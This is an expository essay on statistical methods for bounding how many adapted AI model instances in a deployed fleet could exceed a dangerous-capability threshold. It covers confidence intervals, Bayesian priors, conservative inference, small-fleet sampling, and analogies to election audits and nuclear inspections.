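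*Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) recommends the Wilson interval for most practical work, but Clopper–Pearson when it is essential to be conservative. That seems clearly essential for a published claim that few instances can break into networks. Mid-P would be reasonable for an internal chart that tracks the share from month to month. Unlike Wilson and Jeffreys, it meets a compromise standard proposed by Garthwaite and colleagues, under which coverage may dip below 95% at particular shares but must average at least 95% between each drop in the saw-tooth and the next. They prove that mid-P meets this standard for samples of up to 200 at the usual confidence levels.

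### Bounding a share and estimating it

An upper bound of 1% is compatible with a true share of 0.9%, 0.01% or zero. To learn which is closest, a company has to estimate the share, which takes far more tests.

McGrath and Burke measure the precision of an estimate by its relative margin of error, which is half the width of the interval divided by the share. This accounts for the size of the share, since a margin of 0.4 percentage points is excellent for a share of 30% but useless for one of 0.1%. They recommend relative margins between 10% and 50%. If the true share is 1%, a relative margin of 40% means an interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.4%. For a two-sided 95% interval, this takes about 2,400 tests with the textbook formula, 2,500 with Wilson and 3,300 with Clopper–Pearson. A true share of 0.1% requires ten times as many tests.

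By comparison, 299 tests with no exceedances are enough for an upper bound of 1%, and 773 are enough even with three exceedances. Estimating the share takes more tests because the sample has to contain exceedances, which a bound doesn't require. With the textbook formula, the expected number of exceedances for a relative margin of 40% is about 1.96²/0.4², or 24, whatever the share. A developer would presumably act well before finding 24 instances able to break into networks.

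In McGrath and Burke's case study of a COVID-19 vaccine trial, 8 of the 21,720 people who received the vaccine (0.037%) fell ill with COVID-19 after the second dose. If that were the true share, the textbook interval would cover it only 89.2% of the time at this sample size, compared with 96.9% for Clopper–Pearson and 95.2% for Wilson. The relative margins are around 70% for all the methods, and McGrath and Burke judge the intervals impractically wide. Although the estimate is vague, the data give a very good upper bound, because the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit for 8 cases is 0.066%.

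McGrath and Burke's overall ranking of methods also needs to be read with care. They asked how many observations each method needs before its coverage stays within one percentage point of 95% and its relative margin stays below 50%. For a share of 1%, Wilson needs 2,600, the textbook formula 8,000 and Clopper–Pearson 10,000. But this criterion counts coverage above 96% as a failure, and Clopper–Pearson often exceeds that. This is no reason to prefer the textbook formula for an upper bound, since the textbook formula's coverage tends to be too low. With looser tolerances, they find that the methods perform similarly in many cases.

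### What one exceedance proves

One exceedance means that at least one adapted instance is above the threshold, so p is not zero. Clean tests could settle whether p is zero only if they covered the whole fleet. The conclusion from an exceedance involves no confidence level and doesn't require a random sample, but it does require a correct test result. The first step after an exceedance is therefore to check it, for example by rerunning the 50 tasks on a fresh copy of the same instance.

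When the first tested instance exceeds the threshold, the observed share jumps from 0 to 1/n, an infinite relative increase, as Cook points out in *First time seeing a rare event*. The upper bound rises far less, from 3.00/n to 4.74/n. A company that had reported its clean sample as a bound of 0.3%, not as proof of safety, would have to raise that figure to 0.47% but wouldn't have to retract anything about the share.

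A random sample also gives a lower bound, which shows how rare the hazardous instances could be. It is the share at which x or more exceedances would occur only 5% of the time. For one exceedance, the equation is

1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.05

and the solution is about 0.051/n. Brown and colleagues tabulate the numerators as 0.051, 0.355 and 0.818 for one, two and three exceedances. With one exceedance in 1,000 tests, the lower bound is 0.0051%, or about 51 instances in the fleet of one million. The hazardous instance that the company found is therefore unlikely to be the only one.

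Together, the two one-sided bounds form a 90% interval, since each has a 5% risk of error. For one exceedance in 1,000 tests, the interval runs from 0.005% to 0.47%, so the upper bound is about 90 times the lower. For three exceedances, it runs from 0.08% to 0.77%, and the upper bound is less than 10 times the lower. A few exceedances therefore narrow the range of plausible shares in relative terms, even though each one raises the upper bound.

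The lower bound matters most for what the company does next. If the company were sure that only one instance was hazardous, it could just withdraw that one. With a lower bound of 51, withdrawing the one it found would probably leave dozens of hazardous instances in use.

### Clopper–Pearson bounds on a language model's outputs

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a different question, the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce many harmless answers and then a harmful one. The researchers sampled answers from small open models to prompts about explosives, Wi-Fi hacking and bank robbery, labelled each answer harmful or harmless, and computed two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals.

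Each experiment generated at most about 1,000 tokens, or word fragments. None of the sampled answers was harmful, so every lower limit was zero, and the upper limits ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. Under the formula for a sample with no harmful answers, those two upper limits correspond to about 95 and 11 answers. The high upper limits therefore result from small samples and are not evidence that the models are dangerous.

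In a separate illustration at 99% confidence, a setting that made the model's choices more random produced four harmful answers, and the limits jumped each time one appeared. Nazeri and colleagues list these jumps among the method's shortcomings. They are not a problem for an upper bound, which should rise after an exceedance because an exceedance is evidence of a larger share. If the only exceedance in a fleet sample came on the last of 1,000 tests, it would raise the bound from 0.299% to 0.473%. Returning to 0.299% would take nearly 1,600 tests in total, with no further exceedances.

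The zero lower limits are a more serious problem for their aim of showing that a model can produce harmful output at all. To get around this, they search the tree of possible answers, steering towards harmful ones, and add up the model's probabilities for every harmful answer they find. The total can't exceed the true probability, so it is a lower bound that holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence. The bounds were tiny, at most about one in a million, but they were above zero in nearly every setting, where sampling had found no harmful answers.

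The search works because a model assigns a known probability to each possible answer. The instances in a fleet have no such known probabilities, so a tester who favours suspicious accounts may find an instance above the threshold sooner but can't use it to calculate a lower bound on p in this way. The upper limits don't apply to a fleet either, because the unit in that experiment is one answer to one prompt, not one instance.

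## Prior beliefs and what they add to a clean sample

The upper bound from a clean sample doesn't give the probability that p lies below it. To calculate that probability, the company needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for p based on what it believed before testing. Combining the prior with the test results gives a posterior, the distribution that describes what the company should believe after testing. The 95% posterior limit replaces the upper bound, and is the share that p has a 95% posterior probability of lying below.

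A company with good reason to think that hazardous instances are rare can run fewer tests if it includes that belief as a prior. But part of its conclusion then comes from the prior, and that part can be surprisingly large after a clean sample.

### How test results update a beta prior

Most calculations of this kind start from a beta distribution because the arithmetic stays simple. Under a Beta(a, b) prior, the density at each share p is proportional to

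p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The probability of x exceedances in n tests is proportional to p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x). By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the product of the two, so the exponents add:

p^(a + x − 1) · (1 − p)^(b + n − x − 1)

A Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + x, b + n − x) posterior after x exceedances in n tests. If the company starts from Beta(1, 1) and finds one exceedance in 1,000 tests, its posterior is Beta(2, 1000) and its 95% upper limit is 0.473%, practically the same as the Clopper–Pearson bound.

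Winkler and colleagues interpret the prior as an imaginary earlier sample of a + b tests, of which a exceeded the threshold. The ratio a/(a + b) is the average share the company expects, and a + b determines how much weight this expectation gets relative to real tests.

### Priors for a tester who claims to know nothing

A tester with no opinion might treat all shares from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. This is the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more probability near 0 and 100%. Some statisticians prefer Beta(0, 0), the limiting case, which favors those two ends even more strongly.

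| Prior | 95% limit after n clean tests | Limit for n = 1,000 | Clean tests for 1% | Clean tests for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | about 3/(n + 1) | 0.299% | 298 | 2,994 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | about 1.92/n | 0.192% | about 190 | about 1,920 |
| Beta(0, 0) | none | none | none | none |

So two testers who both claim no prior knowledge, one using a uniform prior and the other a Jeffreys prior, differ by more than 100 in the number of clean tests they need to rule out 1%. The choice of prior still matters in a large clean sample, unlike in most statistical problems, because clean tests increase only b. The other parameter stays at 1 for the uniform prior and ½ for the Jeffreys prior, and the uniform limit remains about 1.56 times the Jeffreys limit however many clean tests follow.

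A Beta(0, 0) prior gives no 95% limit, because after n clean tests the posterior would be Beta(0, n), whose density rises so steeply near zero that the area under it is infinite. Beta(0.001, 0.001) does give a limit, but an unusable one, because a single clean test would push it far below one in a million, the share that one instance makes up in the company's fleet.

### The dispute over which prior to use

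Winkler and colleagues conclude from such differences that these priors are not really uninformative when the count is zero. They also consider the priors implausible as beliefs, since each gives a 50% chance that p is above one half. A company that believed this about its assistant would probably not have deployed it.

They recommend using what one knows. Their example is again the contrast agent that caused no reaction in 167 patients, for which the rule of three gave a limit of 1.8%. They set the prior mean at the old agent's known risk of 0.15% and assume a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%, five times the old one. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both judgments and carries the weight of 28 patients. The posterior limit is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three limit. It stays at or below 0.4% when they vary the prior's weight from 1 to 5,000 patients and keep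 the mean fixed.

The shape of this prior matters more than its weight, which equals 28 imaginary patients against 167 real ones. Because a is only 0.042, half of the prior probability falls on risks below about 1.4 in a billion. This gives even odds that the new agent is at least about a million times safer than the old one, which neither of the stated judgments implies. A Beta(1, 398) prior also gives a 95% chance of a risk below 0.75%, with a somewhat higher mean of 0.25%, but its posterior limit is 0.53%, nearly five times the limit from the first prior.

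Beta priors with *a* below 1 all have infinite density at zero, the share that makes a clean sample most likely. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008) examined the case of zero events in *A Comparison of Bayes–Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*, and *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009) recommended the uniform prior. Among the common priors for ignorance, only the uniform prior and Zellner's prior agree with the rule of three. In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, Tuyl (2017) also argues for the uniform prior in tests with more than two possible results, where a rival "overall objective" prior does badly when some counts are zero.

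The uniform prior has a practical advantage for a published bound. Its limit almost coincides with Clopper–Pearson's, so unlike the Jeffreys limit, it has a coverage guarantee even for readers who reject the prior. But the uniform prior isn't a worst case. In the earlier example of the regulator with 1,000 fleets, the probability that p was below the bound after a clean sample was only 37%, while a regulator who assumed a uniform prior would have put it at 95%.

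Winkler and colleagues also object to reporting a high limit just to be safe. One of them, James Smith, had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the false-alarm rate is 0.023%, the upper limit from the rule of three, and the disorder affects one baby in 250,000, the chance that she was ill is 1.8%. With their own prior for the false-alarm rate, Beta(1, 999), the average rate after those negatives is 1 in 14,000 and the chance of illness is 5.3%, so the cautious limit made illness look less likely. A developer who needs a ceiling on p can safely err upwards, but should not use that ceiling in every later calculation that involves p.

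### A prior as a number of tests nobody ran

A Beta(1, b) prior is equivalent to b − 1 clean tests added to a uniform prior. After n clean tests, it becomes Beta(1, b + n), which a tester starting from a uniform prior would reach after b − 1 + n clean tests. The Beta(1, 999) prior for the screening programme is therefore equivalent to 998 clean tests, and a company that adopted Beta(1, 299) would have a 95% limit just under 1% before testing any instances.

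This suggests a simple way to check a proposed prior. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) discusses asking an expert only whether certain borderline priors are plausible, which is much easier than asking for a whole distribution. If the company has 200 clean tests and wants a limit of 1%, it needs b = 99, so it can ask its experts whether what they knew before testing was as informative as 98 clean tests of this fleet.

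### Evidence from earlier rounds

The best candidate is an earlier round of tests on the same fleet. If nothing had changed since, 1,000 clean tests from last quarter would count in full. Because the instances have kept adapting, the tester can multiply the old counts by a weight w between 0 and 1. An earlier round with x₀ exceedances in n₀ tests then turns a uniform prior into

Beta(1 + w · x₀, 1 + w · (n₀ − x₀))

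With 300 new clean tests on top of the 1,000 old ones, the 95% limit depends heavily on w:

| Weight of the earlier round | Old tests count as | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.990% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.744% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.373% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.230% |

No formula determines w, and a fixed weight can lead to absurd results. At w = 0.1, a million old tests would count as 100,000 new ones, even if every instance had changed since. If the fleet can drift, old tests should count as at most some set number of new ones, no matter how many old tests there were.

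A better approach is to look at which instances have changed. If 80% of the accounts still have the memory and adapter they had last quarter, the old results for those accounts remain valid, and the company needs new tests only for the other 20%. The old round provides no direct evidence about the changed accounts. If all of them had crossed the threshold, p would be at least 20%. But an assistant in daily use changes its memory daily, so the unchanged accounts are probably the ones that hardly anybody uses.

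Rebuilding an instance from the same data doesn't make an old result valid again either. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 fine-tuned checkpoints (saved versions of a model). Harmfulness scores differed, often substantially, between checkpoints trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds.

### Evidence from the base model and public derivatives

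The base model's test result is weaker evidence because it applies directly only to instances that adaptation has left practically unchanged. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) provides a rare measurement of how common such instances might be. The study took 80 adapters for two model families from search results on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Of the 62 that loaded, 11 (18%) changed the weights by almost nothing. The share was 10 of 35 for a Llama model but only 1 of 27 for a Mistral model, and the site's search ranking affected which adapters were included. A company could run the same check on every adapter in its fleet, since measuring the size of a weight change doesn't require running the model. It could then rely on the base model's result for instances with a negligible adapter and no memory.

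For the rest, the effect of training is hard to predict. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on harmless data from up to five fields, such as mathematics, law and programming, giving 16 combinations of model and field. In 15 of them the model refused fewer harmful requests after training, and the drop in the average refusal rate ranged from zero to 64.5 percentage points. After training on code, the rate fell by 0.3 points in one model and 64.5 in another. Seth and colleagues conclude that developers should measure the change in each deployed checkpoint rather than infer it from the type of training data. Results for public medical models are also mixed. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), one family of medical fine-tunes was consistently safer than its base models, while three others were less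 safe.

Changes in how often instances refuse tasks can move them across the threshold. A base model that refuses most of the 50 break-in tasks will score low, whatever its skill. If fine-tuning on harmless documents weakens the refusals, the instance can score above 30 without having learned anything about networks.

The audit closest to the company's question is in *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), which compared eight public relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, with that model. All eight scored lower on knowledge and reasoning, by 1.9 to 13.5 points. Four were more resistant to cyber misuse and four were less. The lower ability scores are mildly reassuring, but Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models by hand, including some that their makers had deliberately made unsafe, and one of the eight is the raw model from before instruction training.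 Even if the eight had been a random sample, finding no gains among them would rule out only the possibility that more than 31% of such models had gained ability.

Counts of models without safety training are much larger, but they don't provide a usable share. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 such originals on Hugging Face through keyword searches, but it doesn't give a matching count of all models. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) labelled 11,598 of 17,104 models as uncensored, but they found these models by tracing from known cases, so the 68% is weak evidence of the share among public models.

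None of these audits measured what share of derivatives lies above a capability threshold. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) counted 49,982 models on Hugging Face with valid adapter files, and 299 clean tests from a random sample of those would rule out a share of 1% or more. That result would apply to adapters that people chose to publish, not to a company's own users. At present, the audits give reason to expect large differences between instances, but they don't justify crediting a new fleet with hundreds of clean tests.

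### A common hazard and a rare one after 300 clean tests

Beta priors spread belief smoothly over all shares, while real suspicions are often lumpier. Suppose the company has just given some accounts a new software tool that might let an assistant break into networks. A fifth of the fleet has it. The company gives a 5% probability to p = 20% and 95% to p = 0. After 300 clean tests,

P(p = 20% | clean) = 0.05 · 0.8^300 / (0.05 · 0.8^300 + 0.95)

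Since 0.8^300 is about 10^−29, the suspicion is dead. In fact, 18 clean tests would have been enough to bring it below 0.1%.

Now suppose the worry concerns 1,000 hobbyists who have been training their assistants on hacking exercises. The company again gives it 5%, this time for p = 0.1%, with 95% for p = 0. A fleet with that share yields 300 clean tests 74% of the time, so

P(p = 0.1% | clean) = 0.05 · 0.741 / (0.05 · 0.741 + 0.95) = 3.8%

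The same 300 tests have barely lowered the company's probability from its initial 5%. The company would need 1,650 clean tests to lower it to 1%, and 3,961 to lower it to 0.1%.

The 95% posterior limit is useless here because the company assigned 95% probability to "none exceeds" from the start, so the limit was already zero before testing and stayed there. A report that quoted only this limit would omit a 3.8% chance of 1,000 hazardous instances. When a prior concentrates probability on a few separate hypotheses, a company should report the probability of each one.

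### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few experts could defend a complete prior for p, but many could defend one or two statements about it. Engineers who assess safety-critical software use conservative Bayesian inference in this situation. They consider every prior that fits the stated beliefs and report the result for the worst one.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, trace the problem to the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Experts could not agree that its protection software would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Some people at the time reasoned, roughly, that being fairly confident of 1 in 10,000 let them treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues show that, without test results, this would require 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim.

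Testing without a failure quickly lowers the worst-case chance of failure. In one of their examples, an expert is 99% confident that the software fails on at most 0.05% of demands, and states no other belief. The prior that gives the highest chance of failure on the next demand puts 99% of its probability at a failure rate of exactly 0.05% and the remaining 1% at certain failure, so that chance is about 1.05%. After 50 runs without a failure, certain failure is ruled out. The worst prior now puts the remaining 1% at a failure rate of about 2%, because software with a much higher rate would probably have failed during the test, and the worst-case chance of failure drops to 0.057%. After 1,000 runs without a failure, it is 0.0504%. It never drops below 0.05%, however long the testing goes on, because the expert has stated no belief about lower rates.

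For a fleet, the corresponding figure is the chance that the next randomly drawn instance is above the threshold. Strigini, Povyakalo, Zhao, Littlewood and others have extended the method to other claims. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) give a general solution for claims about future runs without failure, covering any number of stated beliefs and observed failures. They stress that the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another, so a tester has to search for the worst prior again for each claim.

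Suppose the company will state only that p is at most 0.1% with probability θ, and wants to claim that p is at most 1%. The worst prior has θ at exactly 0.1%, where a clean sample is least likely among the shares that fit the statement. The rest is just above 1%, where a clean sample is most likely among the shares that would make the claim false. After n clean tests, the probability that p is at most 1% is then at least

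θ · 0.999^n / (θ · 0.999^n + (1 − θ) · 0.99^n)

If the company instead gives probability θ to "no instance exceeds", 1 replaces 0.999^n. Setting the result to 95% gives the number of clean tests required:

| Stated probability θ | Tests if the statement is "p is at most 0.1%" | Tests if the statement is "no instance exceeds" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 479 | 431 |
| 50% | 326 | 293 |
| 80% | 173 | 156 |
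| 90% | 83 | 75 |

A company that gives the two statements even odds needs about as many clean tests as the 299 that Clopper–Pearson requires, but it can also state a probability for p itself without choosing a full prior. A more pessimistic company needs more than 299. The low numbers in the last row depend on a 90% prior belief, which the company would have to defend, and the audits of public derivatives don't come close to supporting it.

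Two papers from 2022, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, extend the method to tests whose results may depend on one another. Salako and Muhammad warn that even slight dependence can change the answer considerably. This is a serious problem for a program that handles successive demands, but drawing instances at random from the whole fleet avoids it.

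Under this method, a prior belief about the same share as the claim adds nothing to a clean sample. If the company states only that p is at most 1% with 80% probability, no number of clean tests will raise that 80%. The worst prior consistent with that statement puts 80% probability on p being exactly 1% and 20% on it being slightly above 1%, and a clean sample can't distinguish the two. For clean tests to raise its confidence, the company has to state a belief about some lower share, or about zero.

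Bishop and colleagues expect experts to be more comfortable with a claim that the failure rate is zero than with a claim that it is tiny. An engineer can argue that a simple, formally checked program may have no faults, but hardly anyone can put a number on a tiny failure rate. In their example, if 50 of the 99 percentage points of confidence are that the program has no faults, the worst-case chance of failure after 1,000 runs falls from 0.0504% to 0.019%. A claim of zero is harder to defend for a fleet, because it must hold for a million instances that different users keep changing, and would be false if even one hobbyist's assistant were above the threshold.

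## From a share to a number of instances

Multiplying the upper bound on the share by the fleet size N gives the largest number of instances that could still be above the threshold. With a bound of 0.1% and a fleet of a million assistants, that number is 1,000.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the share | Upper bound on the number, N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.994% | about 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | about 1,000 |
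| 30,000 | 0.00999% | about 100 |

The true number of hazardous instances could be zero in every row. But at 50 break-in tasks per test, a company would have to pay for 1.5 million task runs to reach the last row, and 100 hazardous instances would still be possible.

### Why fleet size changes the number but hardly the share

The chance of a clean sample, (1 − p)^n, doesn't contain N. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, work out how many voting precincts to recount after an election, and they explain the point with sand. If a fixed fraction of the grains is black, a handful will very probably include a black one, whether it comes from a cup, a bucket or a beach. The beach still holds far more black grains than the cup. After 3,000 clean tests, the bounds for fleets of different sizes are:

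| Fleet size | Largest number not ruled out | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 0.08% |
| 100,000 | 98 | 0.098% |
| 1,000,000 | 996 | 0.0996% |
| 100,000,000 | about 99,800 | 0.0998% |

If a company tests a fixed percentage of its fleet, the upper bound on the number of hazardous instances is about the same for any large fleet. In a 1% sample, each hazardous instance has a 1% chance of being drawn, so the chance of missing all K of them is about 0.99^K, which falls to 5% at K = 298. A 1% sample with no hazardous instances therefore shows with 95% confidence that the fleet has at most about 300, whether the sample is 1,000 instances out of 100,000 or a million out of 100 million. Aslam and colleagues criticise election laws that mandate a 1% audit for this reason. Such an audit is adequate only if changing the result would take about 300 corrupted precincts, and many elections don't have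 that many precincts.

### Small fleets

The binomial model assumes the fleet is so large that testing some instances barely changes the share above the threshold among the rest. This assumption fails for a provider with 500 business tenants, each with one adapted instance. If 225 instances are tested and all fall below the threshold, any hazardous instances must be among the other 275.

The exact calculation counts samples. A tester can choose n instances out of N in C(N, n) ways. If K instances are above the threshold, C(N − K, n) of those choices avoid all of them, so

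P(clean sample) = C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

This is the zero-exceedance case of the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Most of the factorials cancel and leave a product of K fractions:

(N − n)/N · (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) · … · (N − n − K + 1)/(N − K + 1)

The first fraction is the chance that one particular hazardous instance stays out of the sample. The second is the chance that another also stays out, given that the first did, and so on. For 225 tests and five hazardous tenants,

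275/500 · 274/499 · 273/498 · 272/497 · 271/496 = 4.95%

If five tenants are hazardous, the chance of 225 clean tests is just below 5%, so that result rules out five or more. With four hazardous tenants the chance is 9.1%, so four remain possible. The chance of 300 clean tests is 2.5% with four hazardous tenants and 6.3% with three, so that result rules out four or more but not three.

| Number to rule out, N = 500 | Clean tests at 95% | Clean tests at 99% | Binomial formula, 95% |
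|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 475 | 495 | 1,497 |
| 2 or more | 388 | 450 | 748 |
| 3 or more | 316 | 392 | 498 |
| 4 or more | 263 | 341 | 373 |
| 5 or more | 225 | 300 | 299 |
| 10 or more | 129 | 183 | 149 |

In the table's first two rows, the binomial formula gives a sample size larger than the number of tenants. The exact figure in the first row comes from the probability of missing a single hazardous instance. For a sample of n from a fleet of N, that probability is 1 − n/N, which falls to 5% only when the sample covers 95% of the fleet. This holds at any fleet size, so ruling out a single hazardous instance among a million with 95% confidence takes 950,000 clean tests.

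For a quick estimate at 95% confidence, Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, gives N · (1 − e^(−3/K)) as the number of tests that rules out K or more. For five of 500 tenants this comes to 226, one too many. Aslam and colleagues later refined it to

n = (N − (K − 1)/2) · (1 − 0.05^(1/K)), rounded up,

and proved that the result is never too small and at most three too large.

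The exact method also works when the sample includes tenants above the threshold. If one of the 225 tested tenants is above it, the tester adds the probability of finding exactly one such tenant to the probability of finding none. The sum is 6.2% if there are eight hazardous tenants and 3.7% if there are nine, so there could be up to eight, including the one already found.

The correction matters more when the sample is a larger fraction of the population. It lowers the bound by roughly half that fraction, which is 15% for a sample of 3,000 from 10,000 and 0.15% for a sample of the same size from a million. The IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), an international plant-health standard, therefore uses hypergeometric sample sizes for small lots and binomial or Poisson ones for large lots.

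### Forecasting the next batch

A company that has just finished 1,000 clean tests may ask whether the next 1,000 will be clean too. The upper bound can't answer this, because a forecast requires a prior for p. Under the uniform prior, the chance that the next m tests are all clean after n clean ones is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m = n, the chance of no exceedance in the next m tests is barely above one half. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance of at least one exceedance in the next 1,000 is therefore 49.98%, and the chance is about the same for 100 tests after 100 clean ones. A larger clean sample makes a small p more plausible, but the equally large second batch has more chances to contain an exceedance, and the two effects nearly cancel.

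This result has long seemed odd to people. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, quote the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who calculated in 1847 that if 100 instances had all been alike and 1,000 remained, the odds were 1,000 to 101 against the rest all matching them. De Morgan thought this contradicted everyone's intuition but was as rational as any other result of the theory.

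*Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (Singpurwalla and Lai, 2020) gives the corresponding result for a whole fleet, as part of a study of when a long run of successful tests can certify a product. If every number of hazardous instances from 0 to N is equally likely before testing, then after n clean tests the chance that none of the N instances is hazardous is (n + 1)/(N + 1). For the 500 tenants, this chance is 45% after 225 clean tests and 95% after 475, the same number of tests as in the hypergeometric calculation. For a million instances and 3,000 clean tests, it is 0.3%.

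These forecasts are only as reliable as the prior, which treats "none" as one of N + 1 equally likely numbers of instances above the threshold. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave "none" a probability of one half and spread the other half evenly over all shares. Wagenmakers and colleagues prefer Haldane's results, which they find closer to common sense. After 1,000 tests with no exceedance, the chance of at least one in the next 1,000 is 50% under the first prior and 0.05% under Haldane's.

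That is far too reassuring for a fleet, because Haldane's alternative to "none" is a share that could be anything up to 100%. A few hundred clean tests make most of that range very unlikely, and the alternative gives almost no weight to shares of 0.1% or 0.01%, which are the kind a company should worry about. When the company considered 1,000 hobbyists training their assistants on hacking exercises, 300 clean tests lowered its probability only from 5% to 3.8%.

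### Why 3 is the wrong forecast

If the share p is at most 3/n, then np, the expected number of exceedances in a sample of n, is at most 3. The actual number varies around np. If np were exactly 3, a second sample of n would contain four or more exceedances 35% of the time. Tuyl and colleagues note that some of the literature mistakenly treats 3 as a limit on the actual number in a second sample.

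The forecast has to account for uncertainty about both p and the draw. Under a uniform prior and with large n, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 exceedances in the second sample are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The chance of at most two is therefore 87.5% and of at most three 93.75%, and Tuyl and colleagues put the real confidence of the supposed 95% limit between these two figures. They suggest a "Rule of Four" instead, with a 96.9% chance of at most four exceedances.

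A tester can reach nearly the same conclusion without a prior. Suppose two random samples of equal size together contain four exceedances. Each exceedance was equally likely to land in either sample, so the chance that all four landed in the second is about 1/16. For any fixed true share, a clean sample will therefore be followed by one with four or more exceedances at most about 6% of the time, and by one with three or more at most 12.5% of the time. A company that finds three exceedances the quarter after a clean sample has only weak evidence that its fleet has become more dangerous.

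### Setting a tolerable share

All these formulas require a company to choose the share to rule out, and companies are likely to pick a round number such as 1% or 0.1%. It makes more sense to start from the number of hazardous instances the company could cope with. If it could cope with K of its N instances being hazardous, the tolerable share is K/N, and it needs roughly 3N/K clean tests.

Suppose the company's security staff could contain about 100 assistants that were breaking into networks at the same time. In a fleet of one million, the tolerable share is 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 clean tests to establish. If the fleet grows to ten million and the security team stays the same size, the tolerable share drops to 0.001% and the company needs about 300,000 clean tests. If the company instead kept the limit at 0.01%, it would need no extra tests, but the tolerated number of assistants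 would rise to 1,000 without anyone deciding to raise it.

Election auditors derive K from the harm they want to prevent. In a method that Aslam and colleagues describe, auditors assume that a cheat wouldn't dare switch more than 20% of the votes in any precinct. Each switched vote takes one from the true winner and gives one to the rival, so a corrupted precinct can shift the margin by up to 40% of its votes. Overturning a margin of 1% then requires corrupting at least 2.5% of the precincts, or 10 out of 400, and auditors can rule out 10 or more corrupted precincts with 103 clean recounts.

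The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly chooses its samples to find at least one defective item when the defects add up to a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, according to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*. If a significant quantity were 8 kg and each item held 1 kg, K would be eight.

That arithmetic assumes equal items. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, consider a diverter who empties as few items as possible when their contents vary. The diverter would presumably start with the fullest, so fewer than eight might be enough, and inspectors would then need a larger sample. Adapted instances surely vary more than containers of uranium. One that solves all 50 tasks and runs day and night could do more damage than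 dozens that solve 31 and sit idle, so a company should derive K from the worst instances it can imagine rather than typical ones.

### When one instance is enough

Someone rigging an election needs to cheat in several precincts, and someone diverting material may need to take it from several containers, but a single assistant that can break into a power company's network might cause a catastrophe by itself. The tolerable number is then zero, and no bound on the share is low enough. After 30,000 clean tests, there could still be about 100 such assistants. Even a company that tested 95% of its fleet would have a 1 in 20 chance of missing a lone hazardous instance. Aslam and colleagues acknowledge that finding out whether any election fraud occurred likewise requires checking every precinct.

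Repeated attempts make the objection stronger. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluations that split a dangerous task into milestones and test an agent on each one separately. In one example, an agent fails all ten tries at each of four milestones. If success rates in deployment are no higher than in the test, and every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the results support the same bound for only 10 attempts. Someone who wants to break into a network can usually keep trying, so an instance that fails a short test could still succeed in a long campaign.

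### Why testing alone cannot show extreme safety

Engineers faced a version of this problem when computers began controlling airliners. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Such a strict limit is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

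They then ask how much testing would show that software meets it. For an observer with no prior knowledge, software that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a chance of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours without one. This is the continuous-time counterpart of the forecast for the next batch, and for t = t₀ it again gives one half. To have even odds of a billion further hours without failure, the observer needs to have seen a billion already, which is about 114,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini add that a confidence bound leads to much the same conclusion, generally within a factor of ten.

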